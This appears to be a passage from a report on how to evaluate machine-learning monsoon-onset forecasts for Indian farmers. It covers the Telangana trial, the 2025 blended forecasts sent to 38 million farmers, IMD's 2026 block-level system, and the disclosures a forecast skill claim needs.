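The farmer with the most to lose gains nothing, because planting is too risky even at the lower probability, 10%. A forecast would help this farmer only if it sometimes put the chance below 5%. The farmer with the least to lose plants regardless of the forecast.

A better Brier score means more value for users as a whole when they all stand to lose the same amount and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Thresholds among farmers in one district are unlikely to be spread that way. A ministry can instead ask the farmers how much waiting and a failed planting each cost, then calculate the forecast's value from hindcasts. For each past season, it adds the cost of waiting if the forecast was above the farmer's threshold, or the loss from a failed planting if the farmer would have planted and the rain stopped. It then compares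 the total with what the same farmers would have lost using the baseline.

### What decision theory implies for forecasts

Aitken and colleagues, whose work supported India's 2025 onset forecasts, generalize this reasoning. They consider a forecaster who writes to many farmers without knowing their land, savings or access to irrigation. They start from Blackwell's informativeness theorem, which describes when one source of information is at least as good as another for every user. A calibrated probability serves a varied group better than a yes-or-no instruction derived from it, because users can turn the probability into an instruction but cannot recover the probability from the instruction.

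This assumes that farmers understand the probability. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that understanding varies with wording and context, and call for careful testing of messages. If most recipients read "30%" as "it won't happen", a plain instruction could do less harm than a probability.

They also argue that even a calibrated forecast can hurt farmers who take it at face value. Suppose the farmer with a threshold of 20% can tell from local signs whether the chance that the rain stops is 30% or zero, and each is true in half of all seasons. A farmer who acts on those signs waits in half the seasons and plants safely in the rest, at an average cost of 5. A forecaster who can't see the signs gives 15% every year, which is perfectly calibrated. A farmer who trusts this forecast over the signs always plants and loses 7.5 on average.

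Aitken and colleagues conclude that a forecast is certain to help such farmers on average only if it includes what they already know. No forecaster can collect every farmer's private knowledge, so Aitken and colleagues recommend that forecasts include relevant public information. For monsoon onset, this information includes whether the rains have already started, so they use the evolving-expectations baseline described earlier.

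They also argue that evaluators should measure whether farmers change their decisions, rather than one season's yields or profits. If the chance that the rain stops is 10%, the farmer with a threshold of 20% is right to plant, but will lose 50 in one season out of ten. An evaluation in that season would make a good forecast look harmful. Studying more farmers in the same district doesn't solve the problem, because they all had the same weather.

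Profits can be a misleading measure of a forecast's value, even over many seasons. A farmer worried about drought might respond to an accurate forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed with a lower average yield. The farmer would earn less on average but be safer, and may be better off. Decisions are also easier to measure than profits, which depend on pests, prices and many other factors, so a trial that measures decisions can use a smaller sample.

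### People also change decisions because of bad forecasts

A trial that counts every changed decision as a success may be counting some mistakes. In the first example, a farmer who would have waited might plant because of the mistaken 10% forecast, at an average cost of 5.

Aitken and colleagues claim that changed decisions show a benefit only when farmers correctly understand the forecast. Farmers must understand how reliable the forecast is as well as what its words mean, so a farmer who believes an overconfident forecast doesn't meet this condition. Since few farmers can check a new forecast's calibration themselves, someone else must check it before changed decisions can count as evidence of benefit.

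The objection therefore shows that the test is not enough on its own, but it doesn't undermine the wider framework, which also requires calibration and a fair baseline. A forecast can't improve farmers' decisions unless they respond to it, but their response shows only that the forecast matters to them. An evaluation over many past seasons is needed to show whether it is likely to help. A programme that reports only how many farmers acted on its messages has left out that evaluation.

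Rosenzweig and Udry found in *Forecasting Profitability* that Indian farmers responded more strongly to the government's forecast of total monsoon rainfall in areas where the forecast had more skill, and not at all where it had none. This suggests that people can learn to ignore a poor forecast, which may protect farmers to some extent. But farmers have no local record by which to judge a new forecast, and they may trust it because they trust whoever sends it. They may also lose money while they learn.

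### The Telangana trial

The most detailed evidence on onset forecasts comes from Telangana, in southern India. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages to three groups before the 2022 monsoon. They offered a forecast in 100 villages and insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and used the other 100 as a control group. The sample had 1,240 households in two districts and excluded heavily irrigated villages.

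The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany produced the forecast about 40 days before the rains were due. ICRISAT, an agricultural research organisation that farmers in the area know well, helped deliver it. Farmers learned that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause, and become continuous after 29 June. They also learned that the forecast had been within a week of the actual start in 37 of the previous 50 years.

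That record looks better than climatology. If onset dates follow a bell curve with the spread that Burlig and colleagues report, a forecast of the average date would be within a week of the actual onset in roughly a quarter to a half of years. But the Potsdam method dates from 2016, so only the seasons since then are certain to have been unknown to its developers when they designed it.

Before giving the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over two-week periods to show when they expected the rains. They asked again about two weeks later. The forecast brought farmers' expectations 26%, or about two and a half days, closer to the actual onset.

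What farmers then did depended on what they had expected. A later monsoon usually means a worse season. According to Burlig and colleagues, a delay of three weeks reduces rice yields by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%. The forecast was therefore bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. The table compares each third of the farmers with control farmers who had similar expectations:

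| Farmers' expectation before the forecast | Land cultivated | Spending on inputs | Share growing a cash crop | Farm profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rain (bad news) | −22% | no clear change | no clear change | −$401 (weak evidence) |
| About average | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Late rain (good news) | +21% (weak evidence) | +31% | +17 percentage points | no clear change |

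The 34% rise in spending reported by the Innovation Commission, quoted earlier, is slightly higher than the 31% in this version of the study. The average effect on investment across all three groups would be close to zero, because the increases and decreases cancel out. An evaluator who hadn't asked about expectations could have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

Farmers who received good news spent more but did not earn more. One likely reason is heavy flooding in early July, which the onset forecast was not designed to predict. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports much larger crop losses among farmers who received good news than among those who received bad news, which is consistent with their having planted more valuable crops. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, good news raised output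 by 57% and profit by about $500, though the profit estimate is very uncertain. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

One season's profits are a poor test of a forecast because unrelated events can change them. The forecast correctly predicted the start of the rains, and farmers made reasonable choices based on it, but the floods destroyed much of what those choices produced.

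Among all farmers offered the forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher than in the control group. An index of well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small effect. Both results are barely statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Livestock holdings and other consumption did not change. The evidence that farmers changed their decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they became better off.

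### Why a year with a correct forecast is not enough

The trial ran for one season, in which the forecast was correct. In the past, the forecast has missed by more than a week in about one year in four. If a miss hurt farmers as much as a correct forecast helped them, the average benefit would be 74% − 26% = 48% of the benefit in a year when the forecast is correct. The harm from a miss could be smaller or considerably larger.

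Farmers who received good news spent about $440 more on inputs and were more likely to plant cash crops. Cotton, one of the main cash crops there, loses about two and a half times as much of its yield to a late monsoon as rice does. If the rains had come three weeks late, these farmers would have had more money at risk, in more vulnerable crops, than if they had received no forecast. This is an inference from their behavior, since the trial did not include such a year.

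The 2022 monsoon was also close to average, so a message that repeated the usual date would have been about as accurate that year. It might have had similar effects if farmers had trusted it as much. The trial therefore shows what a correct and trusted message can do, but it provides little evidence of how much farmers gain from forecasting skill.

Researchers can hardly send farmers forecasts they know to be wrong, so direct evidence of the harm from wrong forecasts is scarce. They could study it by following the same farmers over several seasons and reporting results separately for the years when the forecast failed. Until they do, an agency can estimate the harm by combining farmers' measured response to forecasts with the forecast's past errors.

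### Experiments with other forecasts

The Innovation Commission summarises several other studies, most of them of forecasts or advice sent to farmers' phones:

- In Pakistan, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticide when the forecast was for heavy rain.
- In Ghana, farmers planted and applied fertiliser and pesticide on days with a forecast of light rain.
- In Benin, farmers spent less on labour and had higher yields.
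- In Colombia, farmers who received weather forecasts and market prices cut their labour costs by $103 each, but the estimate is imprecise.
- In Odisha, India, farming advice based on the weather raised profits by $4.50–$13 per farmer on average, and by $30–$47 in areas with excess rain.

The Odisha result shows that the value of a forecast service can depend heavily on the season. A trial in a year of ordinary rain might have found almost no benefit, while one in a very wet year might have made the service look several times more valuable than it usually is.

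These results also don't carry over from one kind of forecast to another. A forecast for the next few days can help a farmer choose when to spray, but it arrives too late to change how much land to prepare. The Telangana forecast came early enough for farmers to change their land use and crops. A forecast issued two weeks before the rains may be more accurate but less useful for those choices.

Estimates of total benefit often count neighbours who hear about a forecast second-hand. The Innovation Commission reports that forecasts spread this way in Pakistan, where farmers who received none also changed what they did if more of their peers had received them. In Telangana, Burlig and colleagues found no evidence that the forecast changed the expectations of other farmers in the same villages. Agencies should therefore measure sharing in their own programme before including it in a claim about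 benefits.

### The claim that AI forecasts saved farmers $560

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* presents Telangana as an early example of AI helping farmers. It reports that "an AI weather forecasting system" led some farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and gave others "net savings of as much as $560". It cites the trial by Burlig and colleagues for these results.

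The $560 is an estimated increase in net savings, meaning what a household has saved minus what it owes, not a cut in farming costs. Down To Earth's *How accurate long-range forecasts of monsoon onset can be climate adaptation tool*, an article about the study, gives the figure for farmers who had been too optimistic about the monsoon. These farmers cultivated less land, made less profit from farming and halved their debt, and their net savings were over $560 higher on average. For all the farmers offered the forecast, Burlig and colleagues describe the increase in net savings as imprecise.

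The farmers who received good news spent up to one-third more on farming but had no clear gain in profit.

The forecast came from the Potsdam method, not a modern learned weather model. According to Burlig and colleagues, the method uses climate data from the preceding months and "statistically identifies" tipping points that signal the start of the monsoon in a particular region. Global Issues' *India's Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024) describes the Potsdam institute's approach as semi-empirical modelling. The method was published six years before the first learned models rivalled physics-based systems.

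Most readers in 2026 will take "AI weather forecasting system" to mean something like the models from Google or ECMWF, and the trial did not test any of those. The World Bank could still defend the label, because its report defines predictive AI broadly enough to include statistical models.

News reports introduced further errors. Telangana Today's *AI-powered weather forecasts help small farmers in Telangana save USD 560 each* (2026) replaced "as much as $560" with "USD 560 each" in its headline, although the article kept the original wording. The Deccan Chronicle credited the state's agriculture department with providing the forecasts, and wrote that some farmers had reduced their costs by a third when conditions looked favourable. In the trial, those farmers spent about a third more.

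A ministry could reasonably cite the Telangana trial as evidence that farmers will act on a monsoon onset forecast they trust. It would need a trial of a machine-learning model's own forecasts to claim that the model makes farmers better off.

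## India's monsoon-onset forecasts, from test to text message

India's 2025 programme is the best-documented case of a government sending machine-learning weather forecasts to farmers. The programme's team published its benchmark, method, code and live forecasts, so outsiders can check most steps from the first test to the text message. Much less is public about the AI system that the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, launched in May 2026.

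### Why farmers need a local date

Much of India's farming depends on one rainy season of about four months. Farmers who sow too early can lose their seed, and those who wait too long lose growing time. Even before sowing, they decide which crop to grow, how much land to plant, and whether to skip the season and look for work in a city. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the builders' own account of the programme, reports that farmers in an earlier study heard when the monsoon had reached India's southern tip but often waited to act until it reached them. By then it can be too late to change crops.

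IMD issues a skilful forecast of the date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, the southern state where it usually arrives first. But Aitken and colleagues point out that this date has little correlation with the start of the rains in the rest of the country. For other regions, IMD published maps of the monsoon's progress and forecast its advance only one to three days ahead, which is too short notice for most planting decisions.

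### What counts as onset

The programme used a definition of onset that two climate scientists, Vincent Moron and Andrew Robertson, designed for agriculture. It has two conditions:

- Five days of rain, starting with a day of at least 1 mm, bring at least as much as a typical five-day wet spell at that place.
- No ten-day period in the following 30 days has less than 5 mm in total.

The local threshold lets the same rule work in wet and dry districts. The dry-spell condition screens out false starts, but it makes onset very hard to forecast, because to predict an onset five days away, a model would have to predict rainfall over about the next 35 days.

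For their benchmark, Masiwal and colleagues replaced the dry-spell condition with a calendar rule. They counted the first wet spell after 2 June, the median date on which the monsoon reaches Kerala, as the onset. The rule removed about 74% of false starts.

Suppose a typical wet spell in some area brings 40 mm of rain. The area gets 45 mm between 8 and 12 June, then nothing until steady rain begins on 25 June. The benchmark dates the onset to 8 June and counts a forecast of that date as correct. Under the full definition, the onset is 25 June, and a farmer who sowed on 8 June may have lost the seed.

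The forecasts for farmers used the full definition but counted only rain after IMD had declared the monsoon's arrival in Kerala that year. In focus groups, farmers generally had not considered April or May rain part of the monsoon. The benchmark and the later evaluation of the farmers' forecasts therefore measure slightly different events, so their scores aren't interchangeable.

Tying the onset date to the monsoon's arrival in Kerala works better for central India than for the northeast. Palicha (2026), in *Monsoon’s first large-scale onset occurs over Northeast India*, describes a study that dates the first large-scale onset in the northeast to around 15 May, nearly three weeks before the monsoon is established over the peninsula. A rule that ignores rain before the Kerala date would miss this earlier onset.

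### The benchmark

Masiwal and colleagues compared six machine-learning models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, the IFS. They scored the hindcasts against IMD's rain-gauge record from a fixed network of 1,380 stations. A finer-grained version of the record exists, but changes in the number of stations introduced false trends. They averaged the gauge readings and the forecasts over the 4° cells described earlier. The main results are for the core monsoon zone, a belt across central India whose states had more than 200 million agricultural workers at the last census.

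They used three main measures:

- The date error is the average number of days between the forecast onset and the actual one.
- The miss rate is the share of onsets in the forecast window for which the model predicted no onset.
- The false-alarm rate rises when a model predicts an onset that doesn't come, or gets the date wrong by more than three days (five days for the longer forecasts).

A model needs to do well on all three. The date error includes only forecasts that predict an onset, so a model that seldom predicts one can have a small date error while missing many onsets.

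For 2019–2024, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most models' dates were about two days closer to the actual onset than climatology's. Most also missed fewer onsets. But their false-alarm rates were about the same as climatology's, and false alarms are the errors most likely to make a farmer lose seed. At 16 to 30 days, most models matched climatology or did worse, although the IFS and GenCast kept some skill out to about three weeks.

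The models were better at predicting the large-scale winds that change when the monsoon arrives than at predicting local rain. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, most had errors three to four days smaller than climatology's on an onset index based on those winds, and most still had smaller errors at 16 to 30 days. Winds over a whole region are easier to predict than rain in one part of it. The index was also an easier test for the machine-learning models because their forecasts were checked against ERA5, which supplied most of their training data on winds.

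All the ensembles gave overconfident probabilities. No model was best on every measure, and six recent seasons were too few for a firm ranking. Over all lead times up to 30 days, the IFS had a better Brier score than NeuralGCM, and both beat climatology. But the IFS was worse than both NeuralGCM and climatology at giving higher probabilities to the periods when the rains started.

### Why AIFS and NeuralGCM

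Masiwal and colleagues give practical reasons for most of their choices:

| Model | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FuXi-S2S | rejected | The team could not run it from real-time data, because its code and weights were not public |
| GraphCast | rejected | It lacked skill several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | rejected | In some seasons it never predicted an onset, whatever the start date |
| GenCast | rejected | It needed too much computing for quick tests on other periods |
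| AIFS | kept | It ran in real time, with low date errors and few seasons missed entirely |
| NeuralGCM | kept | It met the same conditions and also produced an ensemble |
| IFS (physics-based) | comparison only | None stated |

The team therefore chose two models that were usable and had no disqualifying fault, but not necessarily the two most accurate. GenCast matched or beat the other models across 20 seasons outside its training data, and the physics-based IFS was also competitive. Aitken and colleagues say that their method could include physics-based forecasts, but that they prefer learned models partly because these easily produce decades of hindcasts.

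The university's announcement makes a stronger claim, that NeuralGCM and AIFS "consistently outperformed other AI and conventional models at this task". The benchmark doesn't support that. A ministry that read only the announcement might decide to replace its physics-based forecasts, but the benchmark gives more reason to combine them with learned ones.

The choice of models also came before the full comparison. The programme's website, *Forecast Issued* (2025), lists five machine-learning models that the team screened on data from 2018–2023. Only AIFS and NeuralGCM went on to a second test that included 1965–1978. Masiwal and colleagues published results for more models and periods in February 2026, after the first season of messages. The wider test showed no serious fault in either chosen model, but it can't count as the evidence the ministry acted on.

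### How the blend works

Neither model could forecast the full definition of onset, because neither can predict rain reliably for the extra 30 days. Aitken and colleagues combined them with the evolving-expectations model, the historical baseline that accounts for the rains not having started yet. For each 2° cell and forecast date, the method works as follows:

1. The historical model gives the probability that the rains will start in each of the next four weeks, or later.
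2. AIFS and NeuralGCM forecast daily rain. For each week, the blend takes the wettest five-day period that begins in that week and subtracts the local onset threshold. A positive number means enough rain for an onset.
3. The blend also takes the driest ten-day period that begins in each week, as a sign that early rain may be a false start.
4. It multiplies the wet-spell figures by the historical probabilities and by each other. This lets it trust a predicted wet spell more on dates when such spells usually last, and keeps it from counting the same evidence twice when its sources agree.
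5. A regression fitted to past seasons turns all these numbers into five probabilities that add up to 100%.

The regression has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{onset in week } k)}{P(\text{onset after week } 4)} = c_k + \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_{jk}\cdot z_j$$

Here $z_j$ lists the nine predictors for week $j$: the historical probability (on a logarithmic scale), the two wet-spell figures, the four products of these three, and the two dry-spell figures. The weights $w_{jk}$ and the constants $c_k$ come from past seasons. Because each week has its own weights, the blend can rely on AIFS and NeuralGCM for next week and on the historical record for four weeks ahead. An ordinary average of models would give each source the same weight at every lead time.

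This flexibility requires 148 fitted numbers. The main fitting period covers 25 seasons and 32 cells, which gives 800 local onsets, many of them closely related. A regression this large could easily fit chance features of particular years. Aitken and colleagues guarded against this with cross-validation, leaving out one year at a time.

The method also discards some information because it averages the rain from NeuralGCM's 30 members before looking for wet spells. If a wet spell falls on different dates in different members, the average shows a longer, weaker one. The regression can correct the typical shortfall, but it has no information about whether the members agreed.

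### How much the blend improved the forecasts

Aitken and colleagues report results for three periods. The ranked probability score in the table is similar to the Brier score but penalizes near misses less than larger errors. If the rains start in week 3, predicting week 2 is penalized less than predicting week 1. Discrimination is the chance that the forecast gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen week in which the rains started than to a randomly chosen week in which they did not.

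| Period | Brier score | Ranked probability score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024, each year left out in turn | 5–10% better | 20–25% better | 3–5 points higher |
| 1965–1978, fitted on 2000–2024 | smaller gains | smaller gains | smaller gains |
| 2025, live forecasts | about 20% better | about 20% better | 20 points higher |

These figures combine all lead times up to four weeks and compare the blend with static climatology, the weaker baseline for this task. The blend also beat the evolving-expectations model in all three periods, which is better evidence that the learned models added skill. One week ahead in 2000–2024, the blend's Brier score was about 25% better than static climatology's and 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's. The blend outperformed the evolving-expectations model up to four weeks ahead in 2000–2024 and up to three weeks ahead in 1965–1978.

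The blend also beat every fixed weighting of its three components in 2000–2024, even when Aitken and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the results. In 1965–1978, the best fixed weighting did slightly better on the ranked probability score. Most, but not all, of the more complex method's benefit held up outside the years used to design it.

Some of the hindcast skill scores are probably too high. Both learned models had trained on many of the years from 2000 to 2024. The team had chosen them partly for their good results in the benchmark, which included 1965–1978, and chose the form of the regression by its results for 2000–2024. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge these biases and expect them to be small. The choice of cells adds another bias, because the team picked them partly for the skill the learned models had shown there. That is sensible for a service that wants to avoid sending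 poor forecasts, but it means the average score should not be applied to the rest of India.

### What 38 million farmers received

The agriculture ministry sent the forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. Odisha's state government reached nearly a million more by voice message. Precision Development, a non-profit that provides farming advice by phone, led the design and testing of the messages, which went out in Hindi, Punjabi, Marathi, Odia and Bangla.

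Before forecasts went to farmers, experts met every Tuesday and Thursday to compare the blend with the current weather and with physics-based forecasts. Farmers received messages after the Tuesday meeting, and an update after the Thursday meeting if the forecast had changed significantly.

The team also reduced the five probabilities to one window, which was the two consecutive weeks with the highest combined probability, or a single week if that week alone exceeded 65%. Suppose the probabilities are 15%, 35%, 25% and 10% for weeks 1 to 4, and 15% for any later date. The window is then weeks 2 and 3, with a 60% chance. The other 40% is made up of a 15% chance that the rains come earlier and a 25% chance that they come later. A farmer considering a crop that needs a long season would want to know about that 25%, but the window alone doesn't show it. In their own framework, Aitken and colleagues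 advise against dropping information that farmers could use, but a text message has little room, and listing five probabilities might confuse more people than it helped.

The website promised to report how often the chosen window contained the actual onset, which would be the most direct test of the messages. The published evaluation scores the underlying probabilities instead.

### The pause of 2025

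The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May 2025, eight days early. By 29 May it had stalled, and it did not move north again for more than two weeks. The early start had led many people to expect early rain elsewhere.

In forecasts started on 20 May, both AIFS and NeuralGCM predicted heavy rain in the south in late May, followed by almost three dry weeks over much of central India. This happened, and no forecast based on the historical record alone could have predicted it. Extrapolating from the monsoon's early arrival in Kerala would have wrongly suggested an early arrival in central India.

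But 20 May is only one start date. Masiwal and colleagues also scored the two models over all start dates from 2 May until the rains began in each cell:

| Core monsoon zone, 2025 | Climatology | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| Date error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| False-alarm rate, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
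| False-alarm rate, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |
| Miss rate, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| Miss rate, 16–30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |

Up to 15 days ahead, both models were far better than climatology. Beyond that, AIFS was worse than climatology on all three measures, while NeuralGCM had more accurate dates and fewer misses but slightly more false alarms. The university's claim of forecasts "up to four weeks ahead of the rain" correctly describes the range of the messages, but the evidence for the later weeks is much weaker than for the first two. These scores also come from forecasts started from ERA5 rather than real-time analyses.

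The blend's 2025 scores are the strongest evidence in the case because the team uploaded its forecasts to a public archive as it produced them, so nobody could adjust them after the rains came. By mid-June, part of the blend's success came from the evolving-expectations model, which uses no weather forecast. The learned models contributed the early warning, and the blend's lead over the historical model alone shows that they also helped in live use.

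The service did worse than the model in one respect, because it sent forecasts to farmers in 12 of its 28 cells after the rains had started. Forecasts continued in each cell until IMD declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of it, and IMD's criteria differ from the agricultural definition of onset. By the agricultural definition, the rains had started in seven cells before the first forecast went out. Five more cells received one forecast between one and three days after onset. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of the scores. That is reasonable in a test of the model, which wasn't meant to predict past dates, but a test of the service should count them.

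### How far to trust the 2025 result

One good live season can't show how often the forecasts will fail. The 28 cells shared the same stalled monsoon, so they provide far fewer than 28 independent tests. The forecasts are also coarse, giving the week of onset for cells about 220 km across. Aitken and colleagues could not offer daily forecasts, partly because onset dates vary so much within a cell.

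The people who built the system also evaluated it. Michael Kremer, Amir Jina, Pedram Hassanzadeh and William Boos planned and supervised both studies, and AIM for Scale, an initiative that promotes such programmes, helped pay for the work. They have been unusually open about it, and the public archive and code would let another group repeat the scoring with little effort. An outside group should do this before other governments treat the result as settled.

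It is also unclear how much farmers gained. The 38 million are people who were sent messages, and the university was still planning surveys to find out how many had read them and changed their plans. Its announcement quotes one farmer in Madhya Pradesh, Parasnath Tiwari, who switched to more lucrative crops after receiving the forecast. It also quotes Kremer's estimate that such forecasts are likely to bring farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, but gives no calculation. The Telangana trial described earlier supports the idea that farmers respond to an onset forecast, but it does not show that this forecast produced a return of that size.

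Plans to use these forecasting methods in other countries have moved faster than the evidence that they work there. *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, a SciDev.Net article, reports that NeuralGCM is to be rolled out in 30 countries within two years. It credits NeuralGCM with the Indian forecasts without mentioning the rest of the blend. Most of those countries probably have shorter rain-gauge records than India. Aitken and colleagues found that the blend lost little skill when they fitted its historical component to fewer years. That is encouraging, but they tested it on Indian rain, and the learned models may do worse elsewhere.

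### The weather department's own system

IMD launched its own AI system on 12 May 2026, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026). The system forecasts when the monsoon will arrive in individual blocks, which are subdivisions of districts. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that it covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory, mostly in rain-dependent areas. Every Wednesday the system issues probabilities for up to four weeks ahead, and farmers receive them through the agriculture ministry's digital platforms.

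The system combines physics-based models with AI. It defines onset as five days of continuous rain with no long dry spell in the next 30 days, which resembles the definition used in 2025. Launch reports don't establish whether it uses the 2025 blend or any of its parts, so the 2025 scores can't be used as evidence of this system's skill.

The minister who launched it, Jitendra Singh, gave a "model error margin of around four days". Rediff's report includes no test period, lead time or baseline for this figure, and no published test seems to support it. Without those details, four days could be excellent or poor. If the rains are certain to start within the next seven days, and each day is equally likely, always guessing the middle day gives an average error of only 1.7 days, so a forecast with an average error of four days would be useless. If the window is 28 days, the same guess gives an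 average error of seven days, and four would be a real achievement. Singh may also have meant a range around the forecast date instead of an average error.

The "block-level" claim also needs checking. A 2° cell contains many blocks, and a system can issue a separate forecast for each one without being able to predict how onset differs between them. IMD could test this by checking whether, within a district, the rains start earlier in the blocks with earlier forecast dates.

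### A late monsoon and a strong El Niño

The 2026 season was a harder test than 2025. On 15 May, IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, five days ahead of the usual date, according to *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). The monsoon arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin of error had passed, according to the Deccan Chronicle editorial *Monsoon* (2026). That implies arrival around 4 June.

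This miss reveals little about the AI system. The Kerala forecast is a separate product that gives one date for one state, and there is no evidence that the block-level system produced it. The two forecasts are easy to confuse because both come from IMD and have a quoted margin of four days.

*Kerala entry delayed, but Monsoon now advances into additional parts of India* (Indiablooms, 2026) reported that the monsoon had advanced into the northeast and parts of central and southern India by 7 June. The monsoon then stalled on its way inland. On 19 June, the India Meteorological Department (2026) did not expect it to reach more of Maharashtra, Telangana, Odisha, Jharkhand and Bihar until around 23 June. *Around 200 districts flagged for El Nino impact* (Shagun, 2026) describes the central government rushing to update decade-old contingency plans for 150–200 high-risk districts.

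El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that often weakens the monsoon, kept strengthening. By mid-August the sea surface in the region used to measure it was 1.8°C warmer than normal (Kumari 2026, in *Skymet Weekly Intelligence*, a private forecaster's bulletin). India's rainfall from 1 June to 29 September was 12% below normal (Dayanidhi 2026, in *Monsoon 2026 report card*), mainly because of El Niño.

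IMD's three forecasts for the season therefore have very different records:

| IMD forecast for 2026 | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in Kerala | 26 May | about nine days too early |
| Rain over the whole season | 90% of the long-term average | 88% of normal by 29 September |
| AI onset forecasts | weekly probabilities for 3,196 blocks | no published scores known |

The seasonal forecast reported in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño* (Sangomla, 2026) was close. That isn't evidence for the AI system either, since IMD said at the launch that the new models had no connection with the seasonal forecast.

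There is also no clear public record of whether the ministry repeated the 2025 text messages. Aitken and colleagues planned to archive the blend's forecasts again in 2026, which would let others score them even if no farmer received them. In July, Saha and colleagues still listed weak local advice among the problems facing farmers who depend on rain. Their account gives no reason to assume that better forecasts had reached those farmers, though they were not evaluating the AI forecasts.

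El Niño matters for this test because neither learned model in the 2025 blend used current sea-surface temperatures. AIFS does not take them as an input, and the team gave NeuralGCM the average temperatures for the time of year. The historical component doesn't distinguish El Niño years from others. If the 2026 blend kept this design, El Niño could influence its forecasts only through the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. This may be enough for a forecast one week ahead but is more doubtful at four weeks. The team's hindcasts include several past El Niño years, such as 1972 and 2015, so the team could score those years separately without waiting for another.

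The India Meteorological Department (IMD) could publish the missing results in its yearly monsoon report. *Monsoon Report 2025* includes verification of forecasts from a few days to a whole season ahead, and IMD could add the block-level system to the next edition. It should compare the system's forecasts with the evolving-expectations model as well as static climatology, which is especially easy to beat in a year when the rains come late.

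## What a skill claim must disclose so that others can check it

A minister quoted a four-day error margin for India's block-level onset forecasts without giving a test period, a lead time or a baseline, so outsiders can't check it. When a claim does include such details, others can check it in three ways, and each proves something different.

### Repeating, reproducing and finding a result again

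The most basic check is to repeat the analysis with the same code and data. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) calls this computational reproducibility. Getting the same numbers shows that the published results follow from the code and data, but it can't reveal a mistake in the method. For example, if the code mistakenly compares each forecast with the previous day's rain, everyone who runs it will get the same wrong score.

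Even rerunning a paper's code can be hard. Kapoor and colleagues report that two editors of a journal's special issue spent 13 months trying to rerun the code behind its 12 papers, and succeeded with seven. An easier check is to recompute only the scores, without running the model. *Position* (2026), a paper about machine-learning research, proposes that authors submit their results files and evaluation code with their papers. It concedes that authors could forge the files, but the check would catch honest errors in scoring. For a weather model, the files would be the forecasts and the observations, so the checker wouldn't need a powerful computer.

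A stronger check is to reproduce the result with independent code. Van Velthoven and colleagues did this for Zhang and colleagues' comparison of deterministic models on records broken in 2020. Their result for observed wind records agreed with the original, so a programming mistake probably doesn't explain that finding. Their result for heat changed with the verification reference, which rerunning the original code unchanged would not have shown. Independent code doesn't protect against errors in shared data, though, and both groups relied on ERA5.

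The third check is to look for the same result in a new place or season. The Indian blend's 2025 scores are this kind of evidence, because the team had designed the method on earlier years. Success in a new test shows that the skill wasn't peculiar to the original one, but failure is harder to interpret. If the blend failed in Ethiopia, the Indian result could still be right, because Ethiopia's rains behave differently.

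Some fields call the second check "reproduction" and others call it "replication". Anyone who claims to have confirmed a result should therefore state what they kept the same and what they changed.

### What to state, and why

The table lists what a report of skill should contain. The last column gives each item for NeuralGCM's monsoon-onset forecasts, using the benchmark by Masiwal and colleagues.

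| What to state | Why a checker needs it | NeuralGCM in the Indian benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions of one model can differ in skill | The version trained on satellite rain |
| Training, fine-tuning and test dates | They show which test years are outside the training data | Trained on 2001–2018, tested on 2019–2024 |
| Source of starting conditions | Live forecasts can't start from a reanalysis | ERA5, with average sea-surface temperatures for the time of year |
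| Post-processing | A buyer has to apply the same correction to get the same skill | None |
| Target variable and place | Skill for one variable or region is little guide to another | Onset date in 4° cells of the core monsoon zone |
| Lead times | An average over all of them can hide the point where skill ends | 1–15 and 16–30 days |
| Baseline | A weak one makes any forecast look good | Average past onset date in each cell |
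| Verification reference | Rankings can reverse when it changes | Rain gauges at 1,380 stations |
| Scores, with their uncertainty | A small lead may be chance | Smaller date errors than the baseline up to 15 days ahead; too few seasons to rank the models |
| Calibration | Users act on the stated probabilities | Overconfident |
| Misses and false alarms | They cost users different amounts | Both rates published |
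| Cases left out | Leaving out failures improves the score | The date error omits forecasts that predict no onset |
| Who ran the test | Sellers have a reason to overrate their forecasts | Researchers who also built the forecasts sent to farmers |

Some of these items need more than one entry. For example, a test on record-breaking weather uses one dataset to define the old record, and may use a second to decide which cases broke it and a third to measure the error. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend stating all three. When they used ECMWF's analysis instead of ERA5 to decide which cases broke the record, the number of heat records in 2022 fell from 5,129 to 3,514 and the number of wind records rose from 2,971 to 5,838.

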